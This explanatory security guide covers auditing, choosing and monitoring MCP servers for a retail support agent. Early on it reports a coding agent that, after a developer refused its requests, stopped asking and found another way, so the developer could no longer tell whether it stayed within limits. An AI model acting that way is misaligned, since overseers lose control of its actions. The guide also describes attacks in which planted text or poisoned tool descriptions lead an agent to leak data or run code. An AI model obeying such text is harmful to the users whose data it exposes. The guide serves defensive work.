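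Another way to avoid approval prompts is to isolate the agent's tools in a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but hard to maintain. A sandbox wouldn't help Dana much, because her agent has to reach the real order system.

### When the answer is no

When a person or an automatic check refuses an action, the agent may still reach the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits. Agents are often designed to look for alternatives, which is useful when the objection was to the method. But if Dana refuses a refund because the customer isn't owed one, the agent shouldn't be able to issue store credit instead. The approval prompt covered only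 the refund, so the agent's credential has to prevent it from issuing the credit.

The retailer can also test whether its staff read the prompts. Once a month, it could show Dana's team a plainly wrong request, such as a refund for ten times the price of the order, and make sure that approving it has no effect. If most of the team approves it, the retailer shouldn't count approval as a safeguard for real refunds.

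## Judging a server written by someone else: what the audits found

Suppose the retailer wants Dana's agent to track parcels on the courier's system, but the courier doesn't offer an MCP server. Sam finds two community servers, which third parties published without the courier's involvement. One has 4,000 GitHub stars and 40 tools, and the other has 12 stars and three tools. Whichever he picks will hold the retailer's courier credential, and the agent will read whatever text it returns.

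In published audits, the share of third-party servers found unsafe ranges from about 3% to 97%. The audits examined different servers and counted different things as problems, and only some had a person check the findings.

### Why the figures run from 3% to 97%

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, gathered the largest collection of servers among these audits, MCPZoo, with 113,927 servers, of which 64,611 were unique. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, the highest figure in any of the audits.

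*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that low-value entries inflated public directories of servers when the protocol was less than a year old. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, started with 17,972 records and kept 10,121 after removing dead links, projects without tools and duplicates. Other researchers chose narrower samples. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, took 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars, while Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested running servers that answered over the public internet. All of these audits count every server equally, whether it is a student's weekend project or used by thousands of companies, so none of their percentages is the chance that a company's own server is unsafe.

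The choice of what to count matters at least as much. Kumar and colleagues found at least one weakness in 86.0% of the servers they audited, but about 53% of the individual findings concerned missing or faulty logins and permission checks. A server that only one person's host can reach may not need a login. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, a sweep of some 19,000 repositories for the security company TrendAI, left out missing authentication and counted only flaws that an attacker could realistically exploit. They estimate that 3.1% to 8.6% of repositories have such a flaw. TrendAI's follow-up study, *Stars Don't Save You*, gives figures with and without missing authentication, and they differ widely.

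Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an early audit, now mainly of historical interest, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. They examined 1,899 open-source servers, of which 343 were official and 1,556 came from the community, according to *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026). Of these servers, 7.2% had general vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. Some servers may be in both groups, so the combined share is between 7.2% and 12.7%.

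Many audits include a server in their total if software raises even one alert about it. This inflates the total when the software makes many separate checks. Kumar and colleagues wrote 54 queries for one of their three tools. If each query wrongly matched 3% of safe repositories, and the errors were independent, 81% of safe repositories would get at least one alert. The real error rate is unknown, because the researchers tested whether the queries ran properly but did not report how many of the findings were genuine.

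*VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes one of the stricter tools, which counts a flaw only after triggering it in a test run. Zha and colleagues had analysts reproduce a sample of their findings by hand on an isolated machine.

| Audit | Servers examined | What counted as a problem | Who or what confirmed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, 2025 (history) | 1,899 open-source projects | General vulnerabilities; tool poisoning | Code analysis and an MCP scanner | 7.2%; 5.5% |
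| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | Exploitable flaws, without missing authentication | Two researchers, for a sample | 3.1% to 8.6% (estimate) |
| TrendAI | 9,695 servers in public directories | Any issue; any issue beyond missing authentication | AI reports from the sweep above | 60.2%; 23.3% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python servers | Any of 51 kinds of weakness | Automated tools | 86.0% |
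| Chen and colleagues | 64,611 unique servers | Any risk that scanners reported | Scanners; people checked a sample of alerts | 96.89%, but under half of the sampled alerts were real |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the public internet | No OAuth login; reportable vulnerabilities | Live tests, with one researcher checking serious findings | 91.8%; 68 vulnerabilities |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers from 2025 | Flaws in one tool or a combination of tools | Analysts reproduced a sample | 124 of 150 reports confirmed; no share of servers |

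The lowest figure is an estimate of how many projects contain a flaw an attacker could use, and the highest is how many triggered a warning.

### Servers that only lack a login

For its follow-up, TrendAI matched the issues from the sweep with the directory entries of 9,695 servers. The AI had reported an issue in 5,832 of them. TrendAI then removed the servers whose only problem was missing authentication:

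5,832 − 3,573 = 2,259

The share of servers with a problem falls from 60.2% to 23.3%, so a writer could truthfully report either that most servers have security issues or that most don't.

Missing authentication still accounts for 2,054 of the 4,982 issues on the remaining servers, because TrendAI counted it on servers that also had another issue. TrendAI calls these issues "confirmed", but they come from the same AI reports as the sweep, and people had checked only a small sample of those reports. The 23.3% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of servers with exploitable flaws.

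An audit can reasonably leave out missing authentication when a server has only one possible caller. For a server on a network, missing authentication may be the most serious flaw, because a stranger can use the tools without finding a bug.

In July 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources, confirmed 640 servers on the public internet and fully tested 414. Of those, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth login, though some required a fixed token or an API key instead. In the one round that distinguished these servers from those requiring no credential, 106 of 464 (22.8%) let a caller use their tools without one.

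The sample also over-represents open servers. Padilla excluded servers that rejected every opening message or answered with an authentication error, so the best-protected servers were less likely to be among the 414.

Some of the open servers were dangerous. Across the 640, Padilla counted 687 tools whose names and descriptions suggested they ran system commands for anyone who asked. The tests led to 68 vulnerability reports, so at most 16.4% of the 414 servers had a flaw that Padilla had verified by hand. Padilla did all the verification alone, and 49 of the reports were still confidential at publication.

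Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Many were probably test deployments, so the sample is a poor guide to the servers that companies run for years. This is also a good reason for Sam to check any server he puts on a network, even for an afternoon's trial.

### From 17,558 reports to 93 flaws

Oliveira and Fiser published the results of each round of checking, which makes their sweep useful for judging other audits as well. An AI agent first read the code of the 19,000 repositories and listed every flaw it could find. The researchers looked at a few reports and saw that the agent was flagging almost anything suspicious, even though its instructions told it not to. They then added more checks:

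| Round | Reports left | Change |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent lists possible flaws | 17,558 | |
| A second agent removes obvious errors | Just over 15,000 | About 85% kept |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 | About 15% drawn |
| A third agent, using a different model, checks the sample | 438 | 19% kept |
| The researchers check these by hand | 93 | 21% kept |

Of the 2,287 sampled reports that had survived the second round, 93 (4.1%) proved to be exploitable flaws. The rest failed a later check.

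Of the 438 reports, 56.4% failed because the agent ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could change a database through a flaw, even though the server already let every caller change it. Another 17% were about missing authentication, which the agent had instructions to ignore. In about 5%, the flaw was real, but an attacker was very unlikely to be able to use it.

Oliveira and Fiser then applied the 4.1% to all 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 were vulnerable. But the 4.1% is a share of reports, so it should be applied to the 15,000 reports in the second round, which gives about 610 flaws. Even if each flaw were in a different repository, only 3.2% of repositories would be affected, and the true share would be lower because some repositories have several flaws. The error is smaller than it could have been because the number of reports happened to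 be close to the number of repositories.

Correcting for other errors would raise the estimate. The third agent discarded 1,849 reports that nobody checked by hand. If it discarded 40% of the genuine flaws, the worst case the researchers considered, the estimate rises from 610 to about 1,020. No version of the estimate includes flaws that the first agent missed.

The rules for rejecting a report may also have been too strict for someone in Sam's position. Oliveira and Fiser dismissed some flaws in local servers because anyone able to send messages to such a server would already have access to the machine. That reasoning doesn't cover a misled agent, which runs on the user's machine and can send the server whatever an outsider's text suggests. They acknowledge that some of the reports dismissed for this reason may be exploitable, and 17% of that group involved running unwanted code.

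The published range of 3.1% to 8.6%, which covers only flaws in the code, still seems reasonable as a rough guide, though the evidence is weaker than such precise figures imply. A server with no such flaw can still request more authority than it needs, as did most of the 254 database servers that Ma and colleagues studied.

### The flaws that auditors find most often

Three kinds of coding mistake come up repeatedly:

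- Injection: the server inserts an input into a database query or system command without keeping the two apart, so the input can change what the query or command does.
- File access outside the allowed folder, also called path traversal: the server accepts a file name that leads out of the folder it is supposed to use, which lets a caller read or overwrite other files.
- Requests to internal addresses, or server-side request forgery: the server fetches any web address it receives, including addresses that only machines inside the company's network can reach.

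Of the 93 flaws that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed, 26% allowed injection into database queries and 19% allowed file access outside the permitted folder. Another 22.5% let a caller run code, often because the server wrapped a command-line program and passed inputs to it unsafely. TrendAI's follow-up lists 422 cases of requests to internal addresses among the unchecked reports.

Programmers have known about all three flaws for decades. They matter more in an agent's tools because the inputs may contain text from outsiders. If text in a delivery note leads the agent to look up a parcel number with a command hidden in it, a server that checks its input rejects the number, while one that doesn't may run the command. Such a flaw also removes the protection of a short tool list, because a tool meant to read one parcel's status could then do anything the server's credential and machine allow.

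A server from a commercial vendor can have the same problems. TrendAI examined an unnamed company that sells connections between business programs. Seven of the company's MCP servers had a total of 77 reported issues, including database injection and employee directory searches that required no login. These servers are meant for finance, personnel and identity systems, so even one real flaw among the 77 could be serious.

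Sam can limit the damage from flaws he hasn't found. Running the server in a container, which has its own file system, keeps it away from the machine's other files. A firewall rule that allows connections only to the courier's API blocks requests to internal addresses.

### How reliable the scanners are

People who check scanner alerts by hand tend to find that about half or more are wrong. In Chen and colleagues' sample, fewer than half of the alerts were real. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that 56% of the 294 findings checked from its own scanner were correct. When the application-security site AppSec Santa scanned 33 servers in April 2026, only six of the 27 alerts identified a genuine concern. Many of the others came from rules that flagged ordinary tool descriptions as threats.

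Zha and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 100 servers. They counted a report as confirmed only if an analyst could reproduce the harmful effect:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model reading the code without other tools | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
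| Semgrep, a general code scanner | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 0% |

SCAN-MCP did best in a test that its own developers designed and judged, so an outside comparison might be less favorable. The developers did hold themselves to one strict rule, counting a report as unconfirmed when the test machine lacked a login or storage service that the server needed.

These results may be unfair to Cisco's scanner, because the mode the researchers tested checks whether a tool's code matches its description, not whether the code has flaws.

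Most flagged servers could be unsafe even if most alerts are false. If only 40% of a server's ten alerts are real, the server still has four flaws. Chen and colleagues' results therefore don't show how many of the 96.89% are safe. Finding out would require someone to check every alert on a sample of servers and count the servers with at least one real problem.

Scanners also disagree with each other. *After the Party* (2026) examined a registry of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Three scanners had all rated 61,990 of the skills, and they disagreed on whether to flag 23,702 of them (38%). A "passed" badge therefore depends partly on which scanner the directory uses.

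Filtering out false alarms can also remove real flaws. When Zha and colleagues switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, it produced 519 reports on the 100 servers, up from 150. The extra reports included 44 real flaws and hundreds of false alarms. The filters are worthwhile for someone auditing 10,000 servers. Sam has only two to consider, and about five reports per server is manageable, so he would do better with the filters off.

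The risk ratings that some audits give servers need similar care. Kumar and colleagues rate 47.6% of the servers with findings "High" and 18.3% "Very High", but they scaled the scores so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest 100. The bands therefore show how a server compares with others in the sample, and they could be the same if every server were twice as dangerous.

### Tools that are safe alone but unsafe together

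A server can be unsafe even when each of its tools seems safe on its own. Suppose the courier server has one tool that changes the email address on a customer's account and another that sends the delivery history to the address on the account. A reviewer who reads their code might approve both, because the first reveals no data and the second seems to send data only to the customer. But an outsider who tricks the agent into changing the address to their own and then sending the history could receive that customer's data.

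The second tool was safe only as long as nobody could tamper with the address. In general, one tool creates or changes something, such as a file, a setting or a record, and another tool uses it without checking it. Ordinary code scanners usually miss the connection because they follow calls between parts of a program, and here neither tool calls the other. The model selects them in that order while it is running.

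SCAN-MCP looks for these combinations by asking a language model whether each tool's results could affect each of the others, then checking the suggestions with ordinary code. In the 100-server sample, it reported 20 unsafe combinations of two to four tools. The analysts confirmed 19 of them, on nine of the servers. To check that the combination caused the harm, they also ran the last tool in each sequence alone from the same starting point, and it did not cause the harm in any of the 19 cases.

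One combination, on a widely used server for controlling a web browser, could disclose a file from the user's computer. The vendor at first considered the report outside the scope of its security policy, but about two weeks later it changed how the server handles files.

Across all 10,121 servers, 8,422 of SCAN-MCP's 27,123 reports (31%) involved combinations. Zha and colleagues warn that this isn't the share of servers with such a flaw, and nobody has checked most of the reports. The sample is also weak evidence about large servers, because none of the 20 combination reports that the analysts examined came from servers with 50 or more tools. Those servers produced 31% of the combination reports overall.

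A server quickly becomes harder for a person to review as its number of tools grows. A server with three tools has six ordered pairs of tools to consider, and one with 40 has 1,560, plus many more longer combinations. This is a strong argument for the smaller courier server, or for one that lets Sam switch off most of its tools.

SCAN-MCP examines one server at a time, but a dangerous pair of tools can also be split between two servers. The retailer had decided that Dana's agent should send messages only to the address already on an order. If any connected server lets the agent edit that address, the rule no longer protects the data. Sam therefore also has to compare the courier server's tools with those of the order wrapper.

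### Whether popularity predicts safety

Popularity doesn't reliably predict safety. TrendAI grouped servers by their number of GitHub stars and found roughly the same average number of issues in each group. Servers that directories had marked as verified had nearly as many issues as the rest. The number of recorded code changes wasn't a much better predictor, except that repositories with none had the most issues on average. Most of those repositories were copies of other projects and had inherited their flaws.

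TrendAI appears to have compared only servers that had at least one issue. If so, popular servers could still be more likely to have no issues, and the averages wouldn't show it. Popular servers also tend to do more, so the same number of issues may be spread over much more code.

Kumar and colleagues examined only servers with more than 100 stars, so they could not compare popular servers with unpopular ones. They did find that popular servers often fail automated checks, and the study of authorization in 6,137 servers supports this finding. A high star count is therefore a poor reason to skip a review, though nobody has shown that popular servers are as risky as obscure ones.

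A flaw in a popular server can harm more people, which also makes the server a more attractive target for attackers. The larger courier server's 4,000 stars count slightly in its favor for Sam's retailer if they mean more programmers have read the code, but its 37 extra tools count more heavily against it.

Signs of AI-written code aren't a good reason for Sam to reject a server. Oliveira and Fiser found them in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with an estimated 20% or more overall. But the signs include section dividers and large amounts of error handling, which are also more common in long files, and long files have more room for flaws.

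How maintainers respond to reports is more informative, because it affects how long a flaw stays open. Padilla found that some developers fixed a problem within a day, while others didn't answer for weeks or had abandoned the project. Kumar and colleagues found that many repositories lacked the standard file explaining how to report a vulnerability. In a few minutes, Sam can check for this file and look up how the maintainers handled past reports.

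### An order for reviewing a server

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks that can rule a server out. For the courier servers, Sam could work in this order:

1. Confirm that the repository is the original project and not a copy. Look for a security contact and for evidence that the maintainers fix what people report.
2. List the tools the job needs. If the server has many others and no way to turn them off, look for a smaller one.
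3. Find out who can reach the server. If it listens on a network, call it from another machine without a credential and make sure that it refuses.
4. Check which credential it asks for, and whether a narrower one works.
5. Read the code wherever an input becomes part of a query, a command, a file name or a web address.
6. Go through the remaining tools in pairs, including those on other servers connected to the same agent. For each pair, ask whether one can change something that the other trusts.
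7. Run at least two scanners that work differently, such as one that reads code and one that reads tool descriptions. Check every alert by hand.
8. Try the server in a container with test data, a narrow credential and network access to the courier's API only. Record the exact version.

The scanners come late because Sam can judge an alert much faster once he has read the code. Reading a thin wrapper with three tools might take an afternoon. With 40 tools it might take a week, and he would be tempted to rely on the scanners instead.

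If neither server passes, Sam can write his own wrapper for the two or three courier operations that Dana needs. He would have to maintain it, and his code could contain the same mistakes, so another engineer should check it using steps 3 to 8. But the retailer would know exactly which operations the wrapper offers and who is responsible for fixing it.

If Sam doesn't have time for every step, I would skip the scanners before the narrow credential or the container, because those two still help if the review has missed something.

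### What a clean scan does not show

A scan without alerts is weak evidence that a server is not malicious. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers generated for the study. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected four, all of which had suspicious tool descriptions. That result is more than a year old, and scanners have changed since.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports similarly discouraging results from a newer test, in which Cisco's scanner was run on 1,907 sessions using only its built-in rules. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which a tampered server did harm and 16.3% of the others, so its alerts didn't help users identify dangerous servers. In this mode, the scanner reads only the list of tools that a server advertises, so it can't see harmful changes in the code. It also missed planted instructions in unfamiliar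 wording.

Scanners also miss honest mistakes. On Zha and colleagues' 100 servers, a language model working alone found 44 real flaws in individual tools that SCAN-MCP, the most accurate scanner overall, had missed. In *After the Party*, even the scanner that caught the most flagged only about 61% of the skills it should have, according to the researchers' own reference standard.

*Same Name, Different Server* reports that only two of 120 files in which its scanner found nothing contained a real issue. This figure measures how often a file with no alerts has a hidden problem, not the share of all problems that the scanner misses. Most files have no issue to find, so even a scanner that never raised an alert could do well on this measure.

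A report may leave out some flaws because the scanner never checked for them. VIPER-MCP's tool raised no false alarms on a set of safe servers, but it didn't yet check for injection into database queries, the most common flaw that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed. Sam should find out what the scanner covers before relying on a clean result.

A scanner that reads only the server's code also misses risks in the retailer's setup. The courier credential can redirect any parcel, and the same agent reads delivery notes from strangers. Even a parcel-redirection tool with no coding flaws would carry out a misled agent's instructions.

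The host application may not catch what the scanner missed. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) tested seven hosts and found that five don't check the tool descriptions they receive from servers. If a description contains a planted instruction, those hosts pass it to the model.

Finally, a scan covers only the version Sam gave it. If the server runs on someone else's machine, he may not be able to confirm that it uses the code he scanned.

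## Watching a server after it has been connected

Suppose Sam picks the small courier server and it passes his review. Six months later, the same entry in the agent's settings could point to different code.

When a connected server changes, the most likely cause is an ordinary update. If the settings name a package without a version, a new or rebuilt machine installs whatever release is current. The sample settings that Model Context Protocol publishes with its own example servers omit the version. A hosted server can change even more easily, because it runs on the publisher's machines and the publisher can replace the code without the user installing anything. The publisher can also reword a tool's description, which may change what the agent does.

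A server can also lose its maintainers after it has been connected. The Model Context Protocol project has archived 13 of the 20 example servers it lists, including those for GitHub, Google Drive, PostgreSQL and Slack. It describes the archived servers as no longer actively maintained, but its sample settings still include two of them. Another company has taken over the Slack server, so its users now depend on people they may never have assessed. According to *Same Name, Different Server*, 17,190 entries in the official registry, the project's public list of servers, linked to a GitHub repository in August 2026, and 2,548 of those links (14.8%) no longer worked. Some owners may only have made their code private, but outsiders still can no longer review it.

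### A year of changes in the official registry

The same study, published in September 2026, examined how servers change after publication. It covers every version in the registry from September 2025, when the records begin, to August 2026. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one version. The study compared each of their versions with the next, 37,160 pairs in all, and looked for differences in the server's description, its packages and the web addresses of any hosted copies.

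| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Web address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Web address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Web address moved to a different site | 370 | 4.2% |

The study calls a change silent if the names stay the same while the meaning or destination changes, and it found silent changes in 40.6% of the servers. That figure may include harmless edits, because every rewritten description counts as silent, even a corrected typo. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description.

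The 370 moved addresses matter more because an agent that connected to one of these servers through the registry could start sending its requests, and the data in them, to a different site under the same registered name. The protocol doesn't notify applications that have already installed the server. According to the study, most of the moves were probably routine, and it doesn't claim that any were malicious. All 370 servers needed another look, but the census can't show how many of the changes harmed anyone's security. The 4.2% probably understates how often hosted servers move, because only 35.9% of the version records list a web address.

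The registry doesn't record a server's tools, so the census could not detect a new deletion tool or altered code behind an unchanged description. The true share of servers that changed in some way must be higher than 51.1%.

At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published, probably because developers were correcting their entries. Sam would waste less effort by reviewing a server that has been stable for a few weeks.

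Servers with silent changes also had 2.96 times the odds of a serious scanner alert. The scanner was often wrong, and the author suggests that both the changes and the alerts may reflect careless maintenance. Frequent changes are easy to detect and are a reason to look more closely at a server, but they aren't evidence of an attack.

### The malicious postmark-mcp release

Postmark sends emails for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public directory of JavaScript packages. It contained code copied from Postmark's own MCP server, and at first it sent emails as instructed. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

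The security company Koi discovered the change after its monitoring software flagged the new version for behaving differently from earlier ones and its researchers read the code. Koi asked the developer for an explanation. The developer didn't answer, but deleted the package from npm. Existing installations kept working and copying emails until users removed them.

Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident. Its API and services were unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

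Koi and Postmark both describe the developer as building trust over 15 harmless versions, all of which came out within about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first release to 15 September and the last to 17 September, and The Hacker News (2025) also gives 17 September for version 1.0.16. The package was gone by 25 September, so a company that refused to install packages less than a month old would never have used it.

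Nobody has established how many people the release affected. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads in total. Koi estimated that 300 organizations were affected by assuming that 20% of about 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, each by a separate organization. Koi calls this a guess, and one company can download a package many times. Koi multiplied that guess by 10 to 50 emails per organization to estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day.

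Several safeguards would have missed this change. Comparing tool lists would not have revealed it, because the tool still had the same name and inputs. An approval prompt could have shown the intended recipient but not the hidden one, which the server added afterwards. A firewall that allowed connections only to Postmark would have let the copies through, because Postmark itself delivered them. The hidden recipient did appear in the email logs, which Koi and Snyk advised users to check.

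### Flaws in an official Git server

Official servers can be unsafe too, not just fake ones like the Postmark package. Anthropic's Git server lets an agent work with a project's code and its history. In January 2026, the security company Cyata described three flaws in the server in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*.

The server had a setting that was meant to restrict the agent to one repository, but the server didn't check whether later requests stayed within it. Another flaw allowed a request to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. If the agent also had a tool for writing files, an attacker could combine that tool with the server's flaws to run code. The attacker only needed to plant text where the agent would read it, such as in a project's README file, and didn't need access to the computer.

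Cyata first reported the ignored setting on 24 June 2025, but Anthropic didn't initially accept the report as a vulnerability. Cyata sent a second report in July describing more serious consequences, and Anthropic accepted that one in September. The fix came on 17 December, 176 days after the first report. *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the ignored setting as medium severity and lists 2025.12.17 as the repaired version, but Cyata recommends 2025.12.18 or later to cover all three flaws.

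The Model Context Protocol project warns that its example servers are for learning and are not ready for production. The warning is fair for the collection as a whole, but it doesn't excuse a security setting that has no effect, because someone who had restricted the server to one repository had good reason to think the restriction worked.

Each limit a server offers still needs testing when the server comes from an official source, although that source makes impersonation less likely. For this server, an engineer could have requested a second, harmless repository and checked that the request failed. A container holding only the permitted repository would have protected the computer's other files despite the flaws.

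### How quickly maintainers repair flaws

The most detailed evidence on repairs comes from Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers, 35 from the US government's vulnerability database and 18 from reports on GitHub, then read the public discussions and code changes to see how the maintainers had responded.

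| Maintainers' response | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Repaired as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Replied but didn't repair | 9 | 17.0% |
| No response | 3 | 5.7% |

Most maintainers took the reports seriously, but 12 of the 53 vulnerabilities were still unfixed when data collection ended, after being public for an average of 92.3 days. The other 41 took an average of 37.3 days to fix. The averages were published without medians, so a few very slow repairs could account for much of the delay.

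The count starts when a flaw becomes public, so it leaves out any time the maintainer spent on a private report. For example, the Git server's flaws appeared in the public register on the same day as the fix, so the measured repair time was almost zero, although Anthropic had known about the first flaw for nearly six months. Private reporting is still the better practice, because it gives attackers less time to use a published flaw.

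Repairs were also larger than one might expect for small programs, averaging about 204 changed lines across three or four files. Four of the 41 repairs (9.8%) left the flaw exploitable. One of these added a check on the addresses fetched by a server that converts web pages into text, but a user pointed out that the check was easy to bypass. After installing a fix, Sam should therefore repeat the test that revealed the problem.

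Each day a flaw goes unfixed gives outsiders more chances to exploit it, and once the flaw is public, they also know what to write. Suppose planted text can trigger a flaw in the courier server, and Dana's agent reads 200 delivery notes a day. Over 37 days the agent would read 7,400 notes, any of which could contain that text. If the retailer installs updates only once a month, each fix waits about 15 more days on average, and the total rises to about 10,400 notes. After 92 days without a fix, the total would be 18,400.

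While waiting, the retailer can turn off the affected tool or disconnect the server and have Dana use the courier's website. Shi and colleagues propose a milder measure that adds security warnings to the tool descriptions and has the model reconsider each call. In their tests with GPT-4o, now an old model, attacks succeeded in 63.9% of 792 cases without the measure and in one case with it. The published results cover only attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate calls the model would refuse. The measure leaves the flaw in place and relies on a model that can be misled. It is reasonable for a few days, or for a tool the retailer can't do without, but it shouldn't replace the repair.

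### The dispute over how local servers start

People sometimes disagree about whether a reported flaw needs fixing. In April 2026, the security company OX Security published *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, which describes a critical weakness at the core of MCP. Anthropic replied that the behavior was intended.

A host application starts a local server by running the program named in a setting. This is harmless if a company's own engineer wrote the setting. But some applications let users add servers through a web page, and in others, text that the agent reads can alter the setting. An outsider may then be able to choose which program the computer runs.

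OX Security blames the official development kits, which start whatever program the setting names. Thousands of developers build on those kits, so one change there would protect all their products at once. According to the blog flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX Security proposed four measures:

- Start only programs described in an approved manifest, instead of accepting any command.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
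- Make developers explicitly switch on a "dangerous mode" before a setting can include changeable values.
- Require directories to verify the identity of each server's developer.

OX Security reports that Anthropic considers this way of starting servers a "secure default" and holds developers responsible for checking any input they allow into the setting. The MCP project, which Anthropic donated to a foundation in December 2025 according to Tom's Hardware, takes a similar view. It writes in its security policy that a malicious local server can already run code simply because someone has started it. The development kit doesn't isolate the server, so a company that wants isolation has to provide it itself.

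The two sides largely agree on what the software does but disagree about who should prevent its misuse. OX Security has good evidence that developers often fail to prevent it. It ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten affected products, only three of which had a patch when it published its findings. It also placed a malicious test entry in nine of eleven MCP directories.

Its largest numbers are weaker evidence, because the 150 million downloads measure how widely people use the software and "up to 200,000" servers is an upper estimate. A server that starts from a setting no outsider can change isn't open to this attack.

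Blocking risky programs is also hard. One of the ten products already had a list of allowed programs, and OX Security found a way around it. Such a list would not have stopped postmark-mcp either, because its users started it on purpose. The "dangerous mode" seems the most useful of the four proposals, because the kit wouldn't have to determine which programs are safe and a developer would have to notice the risk before exposing the setting.

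Even before this is resolved, the retailer can keep the list of servers in a file that neither the agent nor ordinary users can change, and have a second engineer approve every edit. It should also avoid any product that lets people add local servers through a page open to the internet.

### Pinning versions without missing fixes

Pinning means naming an exact version in the settings, so a server changes only when someone decides to change it. A stronger form also records a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the package's contents. If anyone alters the package under the same version number, the digest no longer matches and the installation fails. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry guide, treats the lack of such integrity checks as a separate category of threat.

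A server usually relies on other packages, which also need pinning. The registry census flagged 425 servers, 3.0% of those it scanned, for packages that lacked a fixed version or a check. This was the scanner's most reliable alert, correct in 39 of 42 cases reviewed by hand.

A pinned server also keeps its old flaws. A company that pinned the Git server in November 2025 would still have all three flaws unless someone changed the version later. Someone therefore needs to follow each pinned server's security notices. That person can install security fixes within a day or two and delay ordinary updates for two weeks. The malicious postmark-mcp release disappeared from npm within eight days, so a two-week wait would have kept it out.

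Waiting to install an update helps only if somebody else examines it in the meantime. Sam's courier server has only 12 stars, so perhaps nobody will. He should compare the new code with the old himself, which won't take long for a server with three tools.

Sam can't pin a hosted server, because he doesn't control which code it runs. He can record its address and tool list, but the publisher could change the code without changing either. If the agent handles sensitive data and the publisher offers a version that Sam can run himself, running it may be worth the extra work.

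### Approving changes to tools

The host application, or a gateway in front of the server, can save the tool list that Sam approved and compare it with each new one. The saved copy should include descriptions and inputs as well as names. If a tool is new or different, the application should withhold it until Sam approves the change.

*Same Name, Different Server* recommends the same treatment for a hosted server that moves to a different site. The registry could require fresh consent for such a move. Until it does, applications can record the server's address and the package's digest at the first connection and warn the user if either changes. According to Model Context Protocol, the protocol's security group is working on requirements for proving a server's identity before an application calls it.

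These questions should go to Sam rather than Dana, who has a customer waiting and no way to judge a reworded tool description. Sam can compare the old and new text once for the whole support desk.

No single measure catches every kind of change:

| Change | Pinned version | Comparison of tool lists | Logs from the backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update to a local server adds a tool | Blocks it until Sam updates | Shows it | Show it only after use |
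| An update changes the code but not the tools, as with postmark-mcp | Blocks it until Sam updates | Misses it | May show the effects |
| A publisher replaces a hosted server's code but not its tools | No protection | Misses it | May show the effects |
| A hosted server moves to a different site | No protection | Misses it unless it also records the address | May show requests from a new source |

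The logs matter most for hosted servers, where the first two measures are weakest. If Sam sees 5,000 lookups in the courier's log on a day when Dana's team handled 200 calls, he should suspend the server's access before looking for the reason.

### Keeping an inventory and cutting off access

When the retailer hears of a flaw in a server, it first has to find out whether it uses that server. Koi points out that developers often install MCP servers on their own, so the servers don't appear in the company's software list. An inventory should record each server's publisher, exact version, location and owner, and the agents and credentials connected to it. Sam can find missing entries by searching the settings of the host applications on staff computers. He should repeat the search regularly, because a colleague may need only a minute to add a server.

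The entry for the credential lets the retailer act quickly. If the courier server turns out to be malicious, Sam should first revoke its credential at the courier, which stops every copy of the server, including any he has forgotten. Then he can remove the server and check the courier's log for requests that nobody at the retailer made.

Revoking one credential may not be enough, because the server could have copied other secrets from the data it handled. After the postmark-mcp release, Snyk advised users to replace their Postmark tokens and any passwords, keys or reset links in the emails they had sent. The inventory should therefore note the kinds of data that pass through each server.

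Sam can cut the server off at once only if it has its own credential, because revoking a shared key would also stop any other software using it. He can rehearse this on a quiet morning by revoking the credential, timing how long the courier takes to refuse the server's requests, and noting what else stops working.
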